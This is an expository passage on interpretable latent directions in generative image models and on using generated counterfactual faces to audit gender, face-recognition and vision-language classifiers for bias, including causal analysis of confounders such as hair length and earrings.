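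Restricting the layers did not remove every unintended change. Making a car sportier tended to put it on an open road, while making it more family-like tended to put it in woods or city streets. Turning a dog's head often opened its mouth. The masculine extreme of a gender direction put the person in front of a microphone. The generator had probably learned these combinations from its training photographs. Some edits also failed on some faces. The wrinkles direction aged adults but had no significant effect on children, and the lipstick direction did little to male-looking faces. If a tester applied the lipstick edit to all faces and found that a classifier responded only for women, the difference might only reflect where the edit worked.

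In *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023) also found that GANSpace edits can be highly entangled. They got better-separated edits by replacing PCA with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent coordinates. PCA only makes the coordinates uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition.

### Reading directions from the weights

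Shen and Zhou's own method, SeFa, needs neither labels nor sample images. It relies on the fact that the first thing most GANs do with a latent vector is apply a linear formula, y = Az + b, where A is a matrix of trained weights. Moving the latent vector by αn then gives

y′ = A(z + αn) + b = y + αAn

so the edit adds the same amount, αAn, to every image's y. If An is close to zero, the direction n has almost no effect on the image. SeFa therefore looks for the directions of length 1 that make An as large as possible:

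n* = argmax ‖An‖², subject to nᵀn = 1

The standard solution uses a Lagrange multiplier λ. Setting the derivative to zero gives AᵀAn = λn, so the solutions are the eigenvectors of AᵀA, and those with the largest eigenvalues have the strongest effect. The computation takes less than a second. For StyleGAN, A comes from the formula that turns w into style coordinates, and the tester can stack the matrices of several layers to search them together.

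When the noise vector goes directly into a single linear layer, SeFa and GANSpace's procedure for BigGAN should find the same directions. The noise varies equally in all directions, so the activations vary most along the directions that the layer's weight matrix A amplifies most, and GANSpace's regression recovers the eigenvectors of AᵀA that SeFa computes. In this case, agreement between the two methods would not be evidence that a direction is meaningful. In StyleGAN they can disagree, because GANSpace measures how much w varies, while SeFa measures how strongly the layers respond to changes in w.

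Shen and Zhou asked ten annotators to judge the top 50 directions from each group of layers, counting how many obviously changed the image and how many had a recognisable meaning. In the car generator, both counts were 10 for the lowest layers. For the highest layers, according to the table's caption, 22 directions obviously changed the image and 34 had a recognisable meaning. This is probably a mistake, since a direction must visibly change the image before anyone can recognise its meaning.

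SeFa did well on large changes such as pose. It found no separate direction for eyeglasses, which Shen and Zhou say are too small a variation to score highly on ‖An‖². In their table of classifier scores, the gender and eyeglasses directions both score 0.55 for gender and 0.09 for eyeglasses, although their text says that age and eyeglasses share a direction. Missing small factors is a weakness for testing, because a classifier may depend on one, such as a metal token in the corner of an X-ray, that would rank very low by size of effect.

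For diffusion models, Haas and colleagues searched the activations of the denoising network's narrowest layer, where an edit has to specify a change at every denoising step. The principal components of these activations gave interpretable directions, much as in GANSpace. They also fitted directions to labels from a classifier, which again exposes the directions to the classifier's biases.

### Single style coordinates

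Factors can also be sought in StyleGAN2's style coordinates, which Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) examined one at a time in *StyleSpace Analysis*. A generator of 1,024 by 1,024 images has 9,088 of these coordinates. The layers that build up the picture use 6,048 of them. The other 3,040 act where the generator converts its feature maps to colours, so they mainly affect colour across large areas.

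To compare the coordinates with z and w, Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 faces from the FFHQ model and scored them with 40 attribute classifiers. They kept the 31 attributes that were common enough and, for each one, used only the 2% of faces with the highest scores and the 2% with the lowest. They then trained models to predict the attributes from the vectors and computed three scores, each with a maximum of 1. Disentanglement is high if each number in the vector relates to at most one attribute, and completeness is high if each attribute relates to at most one number. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.

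| Vector | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise vector z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Intermediate vector w | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Style coordinates | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Nearly all the information about the attributes is already in w, but the style coordinates separate the attributes much better. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the architecture, in which changing one number in w affects at least one whole layer, while changing a style coordinate affects a single channel.

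The tester needs a way to find the useful coordinates among thousands. Wu and colleagues first looked for coordinates with a local effect. They computed which pixels respond to each coordinate and compared those pixels with a map of the face's regions, such as hair and mouth. A coordinate counted as local if the same region matched best in most of 1,000 images. They found 1,871 local coordinates in the face generator, 913 in a car generator and 421 in a bedroom generator. In the face generator, separate coordinates control whether an ear is visible, what shape it has and whether it has an earring.

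To find the coordinate for a given attribute, they collected example images that have it, such as faces with grey hair. For each example, they measured how far every style coordinate lay from its average over all generated faces, in standard deviations. The relevance of a coordinate is then

θ = |mean of these differences| / standard deviation of these differences

If a coordinate lies about 2 standard deviations above average in the grey-haired faces, with a spread of 0.5, its θ is 4. A coordinate that averages 0.5 with a spread of 1 has a θ of 0.5 and probably has little to do with grey hair.

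Using 1,000 examples per attribute, Wu and colleagues found at least one coordinate that controlled the attribute on its own for 16 of 26 attributes. For 14 of those 16, the coordinate with the highest θ was a correct one. Far fewer examples may be enough. In tests on sideburns, smiles and grey hair with 20 examples, a correct coordinate ranked in the top five more than 92% of the time when they searched only coordinates that acted on the right region. InterFaceGAN needs more than 10,000 examples with the attribute and as many without.

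None of the remaining ten attributes, including "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones", corresponded to a single coordinate. This is unsurprising, since looking young, for example, depends on skin, hair and face shape together. To change such an attribute, a tester has to alter several coordinates at once or go back to using a fitted direction.

Wu and colleagues also compared the side effects of each method's edits. They changed a face until a classifier's logit for the target attribute moved by a set amount. They then divided the change in every other attribute's logit by that logit's usual spread and averaged the results. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, editing a single coordinate had smaller side effects than GANSpace or InterFaceGAN at every strength of edit. In the examples they show, GANSpace's grey-hair edit also aged the face, and its lipstick edit changed how light the skin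 was.

This comparison covers only three attributes, and all the measurements came from classifiers, so an unwanted change that they don't detect isn't counted as a side effect. Still, the advantage is consistent, and style coordinates seem the best place to start when the factor is local and the generator is a StyleGAN2. They also suit an automatic search, such as AttFind, for the factors that change a classifier's output.

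The method is less convenient for real photographs, because the trade-off between close reconstructions and natural edits is most severe when one searches for style coordinates. Wu and colleagues started from an encoder's estimate and ran only 50 steps of optimisation, which they found to be a workable compromise.

### Training the code to separate the factors

All these methods start from a finished generator. The beta-VAE, which Higgins and other researchers introduced in 2017, is a variational autoencoder whose training pushes each number in the code towards a separate factor. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, describe its objective, which as a loss to minimise is

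Loss = −E[log p(x|z)] + β · D_KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures how badly the decoder rebuilds an image x from its code z. In the second term, q(z|x) is the distribution of codes that the encoder assigns to the image, and p(z) is a standard Gaussian with independent coordinates. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far q(z|x) is from p(z). An ordinary variational autoencoder has β = 1, and a beta-VAE uses a larger value.

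For one coordinate with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A coordinate that ignores the image has μ = 0 and σ = 1, so its divergence is zero. If the encoder sets μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 to record something about the image, the divergence is 0.82. With β = 4 the penalty is 3.27, so using the coordinate helps only if it improves the reconstruction by more than that. This pressure is meant to make the network use each coordinate for one important factor. The penalty also limits how much information about the image the code can carry, so some detail is lost.

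FactorVAE, a later variant, targets the dependence between coordinates more directly. It keeps the ordinary loss and adds

γ · D_KL(q(z) ‖ Πⱼ q(zⱼ))

where q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole image collection. This term is zero exactly when the coordinates are independent of one another.

### Why images alone cannot identify the factors

Locatello and colleagues proved that, in general, no method can find the factors from images alone. Suppose that images come from a latent vector z with two or more independent factors. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, even though changing any one factor changes every number in f(z). A method that uses only the images can't determine whether z or f(z) produced them.

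Two Gaussian factors are enough to see why. Let z₁ be hair length and z₂ the angle of the head, and define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

This rotates the two axes by 45 degrees. A round Gaussian cloud looks the same after any rotation, so u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard Gaussians. Given a generator G that takes z as input, we can build a second one that takes u, undoes the rotation and then runs G. The two generators produce the same images with the same probabilities, but in the second, raising u₁ both lengthens the hair and turns the head. The method therefore cannot choose between them from images alone, however many it receives.

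The proof extends this to independent factors with other continuous distributions. It converts each factor to a Gaussian, rotates them all with a matrix that has no zeros, and converts the results back. Infinitely many such rotations exist, so infinitely many entangled codes fit the images perfectly.

Factors can still be found despite the theorem, but something besides the images has to single out the right code. Locatello and colleagues suggest that this information could come from sources such as labels, groups of images known to share a factor, or the order of frames in a video. Assumptions about the model can also help. For example, independent component analysis can recover the factors if they are not Gaussian and are mixed linearly. StyleGAN2's separate control of each channel may be another helpful assumption. This would fit Wu and colleagues' finding that the noise vector, for which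 all rotations are equally good, had the lowest scores.

Locatello and colleagues also tested six methods in practice, including beta-VAE and FactorVAE. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images with known factors, with six penalty settings per method and 50 random starts per setting. On average, the method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty together explained 59%, and the random start accounted for the remaining 41%. A model with a poor penalty setting and a good random start often scored higher than one with a good setting and a poor start.

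A tester may also fail to recognise a good run, because scores that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, did not reliably pick out the well-disentangled models. Settings that did well on one data set were of limited use on another, where they matched or beat a randomly chosen model 59.3% of the time when judged by the same measure. The measures also do not always agree on which codes are disentangled, according to *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer account of this work. A tester who wants to rely on such a code therefore has to inspect what it does.

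### Asking people what each number changes

Soulos and Isik (2024), in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles*, inspected a model of faces in this way. They wanted a code with interpretable numbers to relate brain responses to particular features of a face. They trained 480 beta-VAE and FactorVAE models on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, varying the length of the code, the strength of the penalty and the random start. They then used a score that needs no labels to select one model, a FactorVAE with 24 numbers in its code.

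They encoded 15 faces that were not in the training data. They varied one number at a time from −2 to +2, kept the other 23 constant and turned the resulting images into short animations. Two raters described what changed in each animation. They labelled a number if a rater described its effect the same way for most of the 15 faces.

Sixteen of the 24 numbers received a label. The raters agreed on 14 of them, and for the other two, only one rater had a majority label. The labels included head rotation, smile, skin tone, gender appearance, background and several aspects of hair. The remaining eight numbers changed several things at once or nothing the raters could name consistently. In an ordinary variational autoencoder with a code of the same length, each number changed several factors.

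The raters were Soulos and Isik, who knew what the model was supposed to do, so outside raters might have labelled fewer numbers. A labelled number can also change more than one thing. Two of the 16 labels name a pair of factors, "lighting/face width" and "3D rotation/lighting", and the smile number sometimes added sunglasses, probably because celebrities in sunglasses tend to be smiling. "Smile" is still a correct label for that number, but the added sunglasses are a serious fault when it is used to test a classifier.

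The eight unlabelled numbers carry some information about identity. When Soulos and Isik used brain responses to work out which of two faces a person had seen, these numbers alone gave better results than chance. A tester who varies only the 16 labelled numbers will miss any response of the network to what the other eight control.

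## Varying chosen factors to test face classifiers for bias

Suppose a gender classifier mislabels 20% of women with short hair and 4% of women with long hair, whatever their skin tone. In the test photographs, 80% of the dark-skinned women have short hair, but only 10% of the light-skinned women do. The error rate for dark-skinned women is then

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 4% = 16.8%

and for light-skinned women it is

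0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 4% = 5.6%.

The classifier's error rate seems to be three times as high for dark-skinned women as for light-skinned women, although skin tone has no effect on the classifier. Hair length is a confounder because it affects the errors and is correlated with skin tone in the test set. If half of the women in each group had short hair, both error rates would be 12%.

A tester who has latent directions for skin tone and hair length can generate a balanced set of faces. Balakrishnan and colleagues did this to re-examine a well-known result. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had tested three commercial gender classifiers on portraits of Scandinavian and African members of parliament. The classifiers made far more mistakes on dark-skinned women than on the other groups. As Balakrishnan and colleagues describe it, the conjecture was that changing gender and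 skin colour would change the classifiers' performance even if all else stayed equal. The parliamentarians' portraits can't settle this because they also differ in other ways.

### Making and rating the transects

Balakrishnan and colleagues made 8,000 images in 1,000 transects, each showing one face in every combination of two skin tones, two hair lengths and two genders. For each transect, they started from a latent vector that was neutral for all three attributes and stepped along directions corrected for overlap. They chose the step sizes by trial and error. Hair ranged only from short to medium length, so the study provides little evidence about very long hair.

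The generator did not always produce the face that Balakrishnan and colleagues intended. For example, raters saw a man in one image that was supposed to show a woman. The researchers therefore paid people to rate every transect image, as they had for the 5,000 random faces used to fit the directions. Five raters answered each of eight questions per image, giving 520,000 ratings for 13,000 images across the two rounds. Collecting them took about ten hours and cost about $6,200. The analysis used the raters' answers, rather than the intended settings, as the truth about each image.

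Balakrishnan and colleagues also used the ratings to discard images. They removed those rated "likely fake" or worse on average, and those that raters placed in an ambiguous middle range for gender, skin colour or hair length. This left 5,713 of the 8,000 images. They then removed children and teenagers, because the parliamentarians are all adults, and kept 5,335.

This pruning made the experiment less exact. On average, fewer than six of the eight images in a transect remained after the first step, so many faces lost the counterparts that differed from them in one attribute, and the test became mainly a comparison of balanced groups. Pruning may also have made some effects look smaller. Faces of ambiguous gender are probably the hardest to classify, and if short-haired women look ambiguous more often than long-haired women, removing ambiguous faces hides some of the effect of hair length.

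The remaining set was still much better balanced than the photographs. In the parliamentarians' portraits and in two large face collections, hair length is correlated with skin colour even among people of the same gender. Balakrishnan and colleagues found a much weaker correlation in the transects, which also contained more men with medium or long hair. Beards and makeup remained very unevenly split between men and women.

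### Errors on photographs and on transects

Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two ResNet-50 gender classifiers, one on CelebA and the other on FairFace, a dataset whose creators tried to balance race, gender and age. They did not test commercial systems, because vendors can change them at any time, making the test impossible to repeat. On their own copy of the parliamentarians' portraits, both classifiers did worst on dark-skinned women, as the commercial systems had in earlier tests.

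In the transects, by contrast, both classifiers made more mistakes on women than on men, and more on short-haired women than on long-haired women. Hair length made almost no difference for men. Changing the skin tone within a group of the same gender and hair length had no consistent effect. Among long-haired women, for instance, the error rates for light and dark skin did not differ significantly.

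The photographs contain too few of the rarer combinations, such as long-haired men, to show this clearly, but the transects include plenty. The transects were also at least as hard to classify as the photographs, and the classifiers made some mistakes on men, so it was possible to compare groups of men as well.

### Estimating the effect of each attribute

Let E¹ be the error rate on images with some attribute, and E⁰ the error rate on images without it. In a perfectly controlled experiment, E¹ − E⁰ estimates the average treatment effect, which is how much the error rate would change if every face gained the attribute and nothing else changed. For the invented classifier from the start of this section, a balanced set gives an effect of 20 − 4 = 16 percentage points for short hair and 12 − 12 = 0 for dark skin. On the unbalanced photographs, the same subtraction for dark skin gives 16.8 −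 5.6 = 11.2 points, all of it due to hair.

Since the transects were not perfectly controlled, Balakrishnan and colleagues also adjusted for the attributes that people had rated. The simplest way is a linear regression:

e = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼxⱼ + ε

Here e is the error on one image, ε is noise, and xⱼ is 1 if the image has attribute j and 0 otherwise. The coefficient βⱼ estimates how much attribute j changes the error when the other attributes stay the same. For the invented classifier, β₀ would be 4 points, and the coefficients would be 16 points for short hair and 0 for dark skin.

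An error rate can't go below 0 or above 1, so they used logistic regression, which predicts the log odds of an error, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of its probability p. They fitted one regression for each classifier, with 17 variables, one for each level of each factor. Gender, hair length, skin colour, beard and makeup had two levels each, facial expression had three and age had four.

The regression penalises large coefficients, which pushes the coefficients for an attribute's two levels towards equal size and opposite sign. Suppose the coefficients were 0.5 for women and −0.5 for men. Changing a face from male to female would then raise the log odds of an error by 1, which multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. If the classifier erred on 5% of men, it would err on about 12.5% of otherwise similar women.

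Balakrishnan and colleagues charted the coefficients on an axis from −1.5 to 1.5 but did not print their values. Facial hair had the largest coefficients in absolute size, followed by gender, hair length and makeup. The levels of age and expression came next, and the two skin colours came last. They concluded that facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age all significantly affect the errors, while skin colour has a negligible effect.

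This changes how an engineer should fix the errors. Judging by the parliamentarians' portraits, an engineer would add more dark-skinned women to the training set. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, as well as children, teenagers and perhaps older people. For the invented classifier, adding photographs of dark-skinned women would help only because many of these women have short hair.

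The transects call into question the cause of the unequal error rates in *Gender Shades*, but not the rates themselves. The commercial systems did misclassify dark-skinned women more often, and this harms these women just as much if the cause is hair length. Balakrishnan and colleagues have direct evidence about the cause only for their own two classifiers. The commercial systems made a similar pattern of errors on the portraits, but possibly for other reasons.

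Balakrishnan and colleagues also argue that effects measured this way hold for any population, because they are properties of the algorithm. This is true of the invented classifier. In any group of women where a share s has short hair, its error rate is 4% + 16% × s. But the formula works only because the effects add up, and in the real classifiers they did not quite add up. The gap between the genders was fairly steady for adults but different for children, teenagers and older people, and the classifier trained on CelebA often classified young boys and babies as girls. When effects interact like this, the average effect of an attribute depends on which faces the tester averages over.

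The gap in errors between the genders also depends on the cut-off, the score at which the classifier switches its answer. In a breakdown by age, most of the errors were on women when the cut-off was 0.5, but the cut-off that minimised the total error was 0.8. Moving the cut-off reduces mistakes on one gender and increases them on the other, so an engineer could narrow the gap without retraining the classifier.

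### Conditions for a causal reading

Balakrishnan and colleagues list three conditions for a regression coefficient to measure a causal effect. The form of the model must fit the data reasonably well, the model must include every relevant attribute, and it must exclude attributes that the attribute of interest influences. They acknowledge that an experimenter can never be sure all three are met.

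They had reason to doubt the second condition. After collecting the ratings, they noticed that their method tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman. A gender classifier might treat earrings as a sign of a woman and so do unusually well on these images. Nobody had rated earrings, so the regression could not adjust for them.

This hidden confounder could conceal the effect in dispute. If dark skin raised the error rate on women by 5 points and the added earrings lowered it by 5 points, the transects would show no effect of skin tone. Balakrishnan and colleagues did not measure how often the earrings appeared or whether the classifiers responded to them, so this remains a suspicion. A tester could check it fairly easily by having people rate the earrings and then correcting the directions, or by removing the earrings with the single style coordinate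 that Wu and colleagues found for them.

Beards show how the second and third conditions can conflict. When Balakrishnan and colleagues lengthened a man's hair, the generator often gave him a beard as well, perhaps because long-haired men in the training photographs tend to have one. They suspect this is why longer hair did not raise the error rate for men. The beard may have offset the hair's effect by making the classifier less likely to answer "woman". The regression has to include beards to measure the effect of hair alone.

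The right approach is less clear for gender, because changing a face from female to male can also add a beard. A regression that includes beards removes the part of the gender effect that comes from them. That is correct for measuring the effect of gender apart from facial hair, but not for measuring how much worse the classifier does on women as they usually look.

### Whether gender or race can be changed alone

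Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) discuss a more basic objection in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*. Asking what a classifier would have done "if this person had been a man" assumes that one can change gender and nothing else. Critics reply that race and gender are social categories, tied up with how people dress, groom themselves and treat one another, so an experimenter cannot change them in isolation.

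Denton and colleagues had built a precursor of the transect method to test a classifier that detects smiles. They trained a GAN on CelebA, found a latent direction d for each of several attributes, and measured the average change in the classifier's score f:

S = average over z of [f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z))]

Denton and colleagues also counted how often the classifier's answer flipped from "not smiling" to "smiling" and how often it did the reverse, because opposite flips cancel out in an average. Changes in apparent age, hair colour, stubble and makeup each flipped some answers, although the mouths looked nearly identical to the researchers before and after.

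The results are consistent with the classifier's errors on real photographs, where it reported a smile on 19.0% of the unsmiling faces with heavy makeup and 12.3% of those without. But the makeup direction also changed the hair and sometimes added or removed a beard, so makeup itself may not have caused every flip in the classifier's output. Denton and colleagues proposed having people rate such side effects but left this for later work. The human ratings of the transects provided this check.

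In response to the critics, Denton and colleagues changed only visible features. A researcher can add a beard to a picture without claiming anything about what a man is, even if most people with beards are men. They chose not to alter images along a direction for CelebA's label "Male", partly because celebrities show a narrow range of gender expression. Such a direction would change several stereotypical features at once. They advise other researchers not to manipulate gender either.

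Balakrishnan and colleagues manipulated gender, which they define as what a casual observer reports seeing. A generated face has no gender identity, and a gender classifier also learns to predict observers' reports. This definition answers the complaint that nobody can change a person's gender in a picture, but it doesn't specify which visible features should change. A heavier jaw, a beard or less makeup can make a face look male, and a classifier may respond differently to each. Balakrishnan and colleagues concede that whether earrings are part of gender depends on the culture. Their gender coefficient therefore measures the effect of whatever their gender direction changed, apart from the attributes that the regression holds constant.

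A third approach states its causal assumptions explicitly. According to *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020), a valid counterfactual image requires a structural causal model, a set of equations that specify which attributes influence which others. If the model specifies that ageing turns hair grey, then making a face older should also make its hair greyer, but dyeing the hair grey should not add wrinkles. A GAN's latent space captures that grey hair and wrinkles occur together, but not which attributes influence which. Images made with this approach showed that a classifier that rates attractiveness was biased with respect to pale skin but not necklaces.

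A causal model specifies what "changing only gender" means in a given study, but researchers have to choose the model, and critics can dispute their choice. This objection is weaker for hair length or skin tone, which are at least visible in an image. For gender and race, it seems safest to report which features changed, because an engineer can act on the finding that short hair causes errors without first having to define gender.

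### Testing face recognition

A gender classifier has a limited number of possible answers, and people can say which one fits a generated face. Face recognition, the task of determining whether two pictures show the same person, is harder to test because a generated face doesn't belong to anyone. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan, 2023) extended the method to this task by having people judge identity.

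They used EG3D, a GAN with explicit control over head pose. They started from 1,000 random faces, and an annotator kept 300 after checking whether the versions made from them looked realistic and matched the intended groups. They then used clustering to pick the 100 that differed most in facial geometry. From each of these they made six prototypes, a man and a woman of each of three apparent races (White, Black and East Asian). For each of the 600 prototypes, they made four altered images for each of pose, lighting, age and expression. Including the prototypes, this gave 600 × 17 = 10,200 images. They blanked out everything except the head.

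To find the directions for race and gender, Liang and colleagues labelled 100,000 generated faces with a classifier instead of paying people to label them. This risks building the classifier's biases into the faces. But people later rated the finished images for skin colour, gender, age, expression and realism, and their ratings agreed well with the intended changes in all six groups.

The images were then combined into 48,000 pairs. In 12,000 of them, both images came from the same prototype and were meant to show the same person. In the other 36,000, they came from different prototypes of the same race and gender. Matching race and gender within these pairs makes the test harder and fairer, because the networks were much better at telling apart faces from different groups.

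### Human consensus in place of identity

The intended identity of a face isn't reliable enough to serve as the right answer. If an edit ages a face so much that it looks like somebody else, a network that rejects the pair has not made a mistake. Liang and colleagues therefore showed each pair to nine people, who chose one of five answers from "likely same" to "likely different". They collected 432,000 judgments of pairs, and ratings of single images brought the total to 555,000.

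Liang and colleagues put the nine answers on a scale from 0 (likely same) to 1 (likely different), dropped the two lowest and the two highest, and averaged the middle five. If the average was at most 0.3, they counted the pair as the same person. For example, if the answers are 0, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the middle five average 0.25, so the pair counts as the same person even though two of the nine people leaned towards "different". With a limit of 0.2, the pair would count as two different people. They repeated the analysis with limits of 0.2 and 0.4 and found the same general trends.

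They describe the raters as consistent, with a typical standard deviation of about 0.3 for each pair. That is more than one step on a five-point scale, and about three times the spread that Balakrishnan and colleagues found for most single attributes. Averaging reduces the noise, but many pairs near the limit could still have fallen on either side of it.

This noise would be a more serious problem if it affected some groups more than others. People tend to recognise faces from their own group more accurately, and Liang and colleagues could not ensure that their raters came from different parts of the world. If most raters were worse at telling Black faces apart, the labels for Black faces would contain more mistakes, and a network could appear to fail when it was right. Liang and colleagues found no significant differences between groups in how similar the raters judged the pairs to be, which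 is somewhat reassuring. They also suggest giving raters pairs of real photographs, where the true identity is known, and comparing the answers.

### Recognition errors by group

A recognition network converts each face into a list of features and computes how similar the two lists are. If the similarity is above a threshold, it declares a match. Two kinds of error are possible:

False non-match rate = rejected same-person pairs / all same-person pairs

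False match rate = accepted different-person pairs / all different-person pairs

A stricter threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate, so Liang and colleagues reported each group's error rates as a curve over a range of thresholds rather than as one number. They removed images that people found too unnatural, then tested three publicly available networks. The table names each network by the photographs it was trained on.

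| What varied between the images | Differences between groups |
|---|---|
| Pose | Clear differences by race in all three networks; the Glint360k network did much worse on Black women |
| Lighting | Fairly even; the MS1MV3 network did worse on Black and East Asian women |
| Expression | All three networks did best on White men |
| Age | The VGGFace2 network did better on White faces; all three did worst on Black men |

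Overall, the networks had the lowest error rates on White men and women and higher rates on Black and East Asian faces. Differences between men and women were less consistent. Using a single threshold for everyone can also produce unequal error rates across groups. With hypothetical false match rates of 0.1% for White faces and 0.5% for Black faces, a Black person's phone would be five times as likely as a White person's to unlock for a stranger of the same race and gender.

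These results don't contradict the transects, in which skin tone had no consistent effect. Gender classification and recognition are different tasks, and a network might use skin tone in one but not the other. The manipulations also differed, because the directions for race changed the face's shape as well as its colour.

The generator could be partly responsible for the differences in recognition. If its Black faces looked more alike than its White faces, a network would confuse them more often even if it treated every group the same. People found the pairs about equally similar in every group, which is evidence against this explanation. But five coarse answer choices might not reveal a small difference in variety, and a recognition network compares faces much more finely.

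Reaj, Fahad and Das Gupta (2025), in *GANDiff-FR*, combined a GAN with a diffusion model to make 10,000 faces in five balanced groups for testing face recognition. They call it the first synthetic framework with precise control over demographic and environmental factors, although Liang and colleagues had controlled both kinds two years earlier. More usefully, they compare their synthetic results with results from three collections of real photographs, and report a correlation of around 0.85. They also attribute 42% of the remaining bias to lighting, whereas Liang and colleagues found that lighting affected recognition less than pose or expression did. The two findings measure different things, and either could change with the range of lighting tested.

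### Smiles, lighting and descriptions

In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP on a larger, 18,000-image version of the face set made for the recognition test. They scored how well each face matched phrases such as "a photo of a friendly person" and subtracted the score for a neutral phrase. They then compared pairs of images that differed in one attribute to measure how much the result changed.

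Smiling changed CLIP's scores more than age did, though this comparison depends on how wide a range of smiles and ages the images cover. The effect of lighting was not significantly different from that of age. If younger people smile more in a collection of photographs, the effect of smiling could look like an effect of age in a test that doesn't account for it. Hausladen and colleagues also found that CLIP gave Black women extreme scores across different ages and expressions. On six standard measures, the generated faces gave results similar to those from two collections of real photographs. Brightness differed slightly between the groups, and the researchers recommend checking whether this affects the scores.

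Some newer audits make faces with text-to-image systems, which are convenient but give the tester less control. In *When Algorithms Play Favorites*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2025) generated 13,200 faces and found that gender classifiers made more errors on "less-attractive" ones, especially of non-White women. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) reports that, on images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, the gender classifier InsightFace correctly labelled 84.8% of "happy" women but only 28.5% of "unhappy" ones. For DeepFace, another gender classifier, the figures were 68.7% and 11.3%.

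Facial expression may not explain all of this, because the word "unhappy" may also change the age, hair or makeup of the woman in the picture. In the same audit, accuracy also depended heavily on the generator. InsightFace scored 9.5% on "unhappy" Black women with images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 1.0% with images from Stable Diffusion 3.5. For "unattractive" Black women, its accuracy fell from 53.0% to 10.0%. The classifier was the same each time, so the images must have differed in something that affects it. Guessing would score about 50%, but at 1.0% InsightFace labelled nearly all these women as men. Either it relies heavily on a feature that the images lacked, or many of the images would look male to people as well. Human ratings of perceived gender, like those for the transects, could distinguish between these explanations.

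### Editing real photographs

Other recent audits start from real photographs and use an image editor to change the person in them. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) changes the apparent race and gender of a face while keeping the clothes and the scene. Unlike cropped, generated faces, these images can show how a system responds to a person in an ordinary setting.

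The audit checked 480 pairs of images made from the same photographs. The average difference was 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it, so the edits were mostly confined to the face. GPT-4o, a commercial model, recognised the intended race in 97.9% of a sample and the intended gender in all of it. However, an edit meant to change only race could also make the person look older or less friendly and still pass both checks.

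Image editors often make unrequested changes to portraits. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) tested several editors and found that they lightened the skin in 62–71% of the edited pictures. The rate was 72–75% for portraits of Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for White people. The editors also changed the apparent race in 14% of the portraits of Indian people and 1% of those of White people.

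Such edits could suggest a bias that doesn't exist, or hide a real one. For example, a classifier might respond to skin tone but ignore glasses. If a tester uses an editor to add glasses to portraits, the editor might also lighten the skin, more often for Black people than for White people. The classifier's scores would then change, and the tester would wrongly conclude that glasses affect it, particularly when the wearer is Black.

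Some requested edits cause more unrequested changes than others. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) measured unrequested changes for 40 kinds of edit and compared them by gender, age and skin tone. In one set of faces, curly hair, brown hair and a Fu Manchu moustache were each among the ten edits whose unrequested changes differed most by skin tone for six of the editing models. Hair is one of the first things a tester would want to vary after the transect results, so unrequested changes have to be checked separately for each edit and each group.

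## Searching for the factors a classifier relies on

Balakrishnan and colleagues chose hair length, skin colour and gender before they made any transects, and noticed the earrings only afterwards. A tester who picks the factors in advance can miss the one that matters most. Several teams have therefore reversed the procedure. They let a program search for changes to an image that raise or lower the classifier's output, and then look at what changed. The altered image is called a counterfactual image.

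Searching among the pixels rarely reveals which visible features a classifier uses, because changes too small to see can reverse its answer. Take a linear classifier that receives an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three color values per pixel, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose it gives each of these 150,528 values a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Raising every value with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowering the others by 0.01 increases the logit by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. Nobody would see the difference, but a shift of 15 would reverse almost any answer. CNNs are not linear, but they have much the same weakness. Researchers call an image altered in this way an adversarial example.

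Using a generator makes it harder for the search to find adversarial pixel changes, because the generator mostly produces natural-looking images and offers no control over single pixels. A search in latent space can still find changes that fool the classifier without revealing a factor it relies on, and much of the work on these methods concerns distinguishing such changes from real dependences.

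### Turning a score up and down

Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019), in *GANalyze*, looked for one latent direction that changes a network's score by a chosen amount. Their main subject was MemNet, a CNN that predicts how well people will remember a photograph. They used BigGAN and searched for the direction n that minimises

L(n) = E[(A(G(z + αn, y)) − (A(G(z, y)) + α))²]

where z is BigGAN's noise vector, y is the object class and A is MemNet's score. If α is 0.1, the edited image should score 0.1 higher than the original, and the loss is the square of the miss. The training used 400,000 random noise vectors, each with a random class and a random α between −0.5 and 0.5. Nobody had to label anything, because an optimiser can trace the error back through MemNet and BigGAN to n.

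On 1,500 new starting images, the score rose by 0.68 for each unit of α, so a requested increase of 0.1 produced one of about 0.07. Goetschalckx and colleagues found that as the score went up, the object usually grew, moved to the centre and became rounder or squarer. The background became plainer, the colours became brighter and stronger, and objects that come in several colours tended to turn red. Since y stayed fixed, the search could not replace a tree with a person, which is an easy way to make a picture more memorable.

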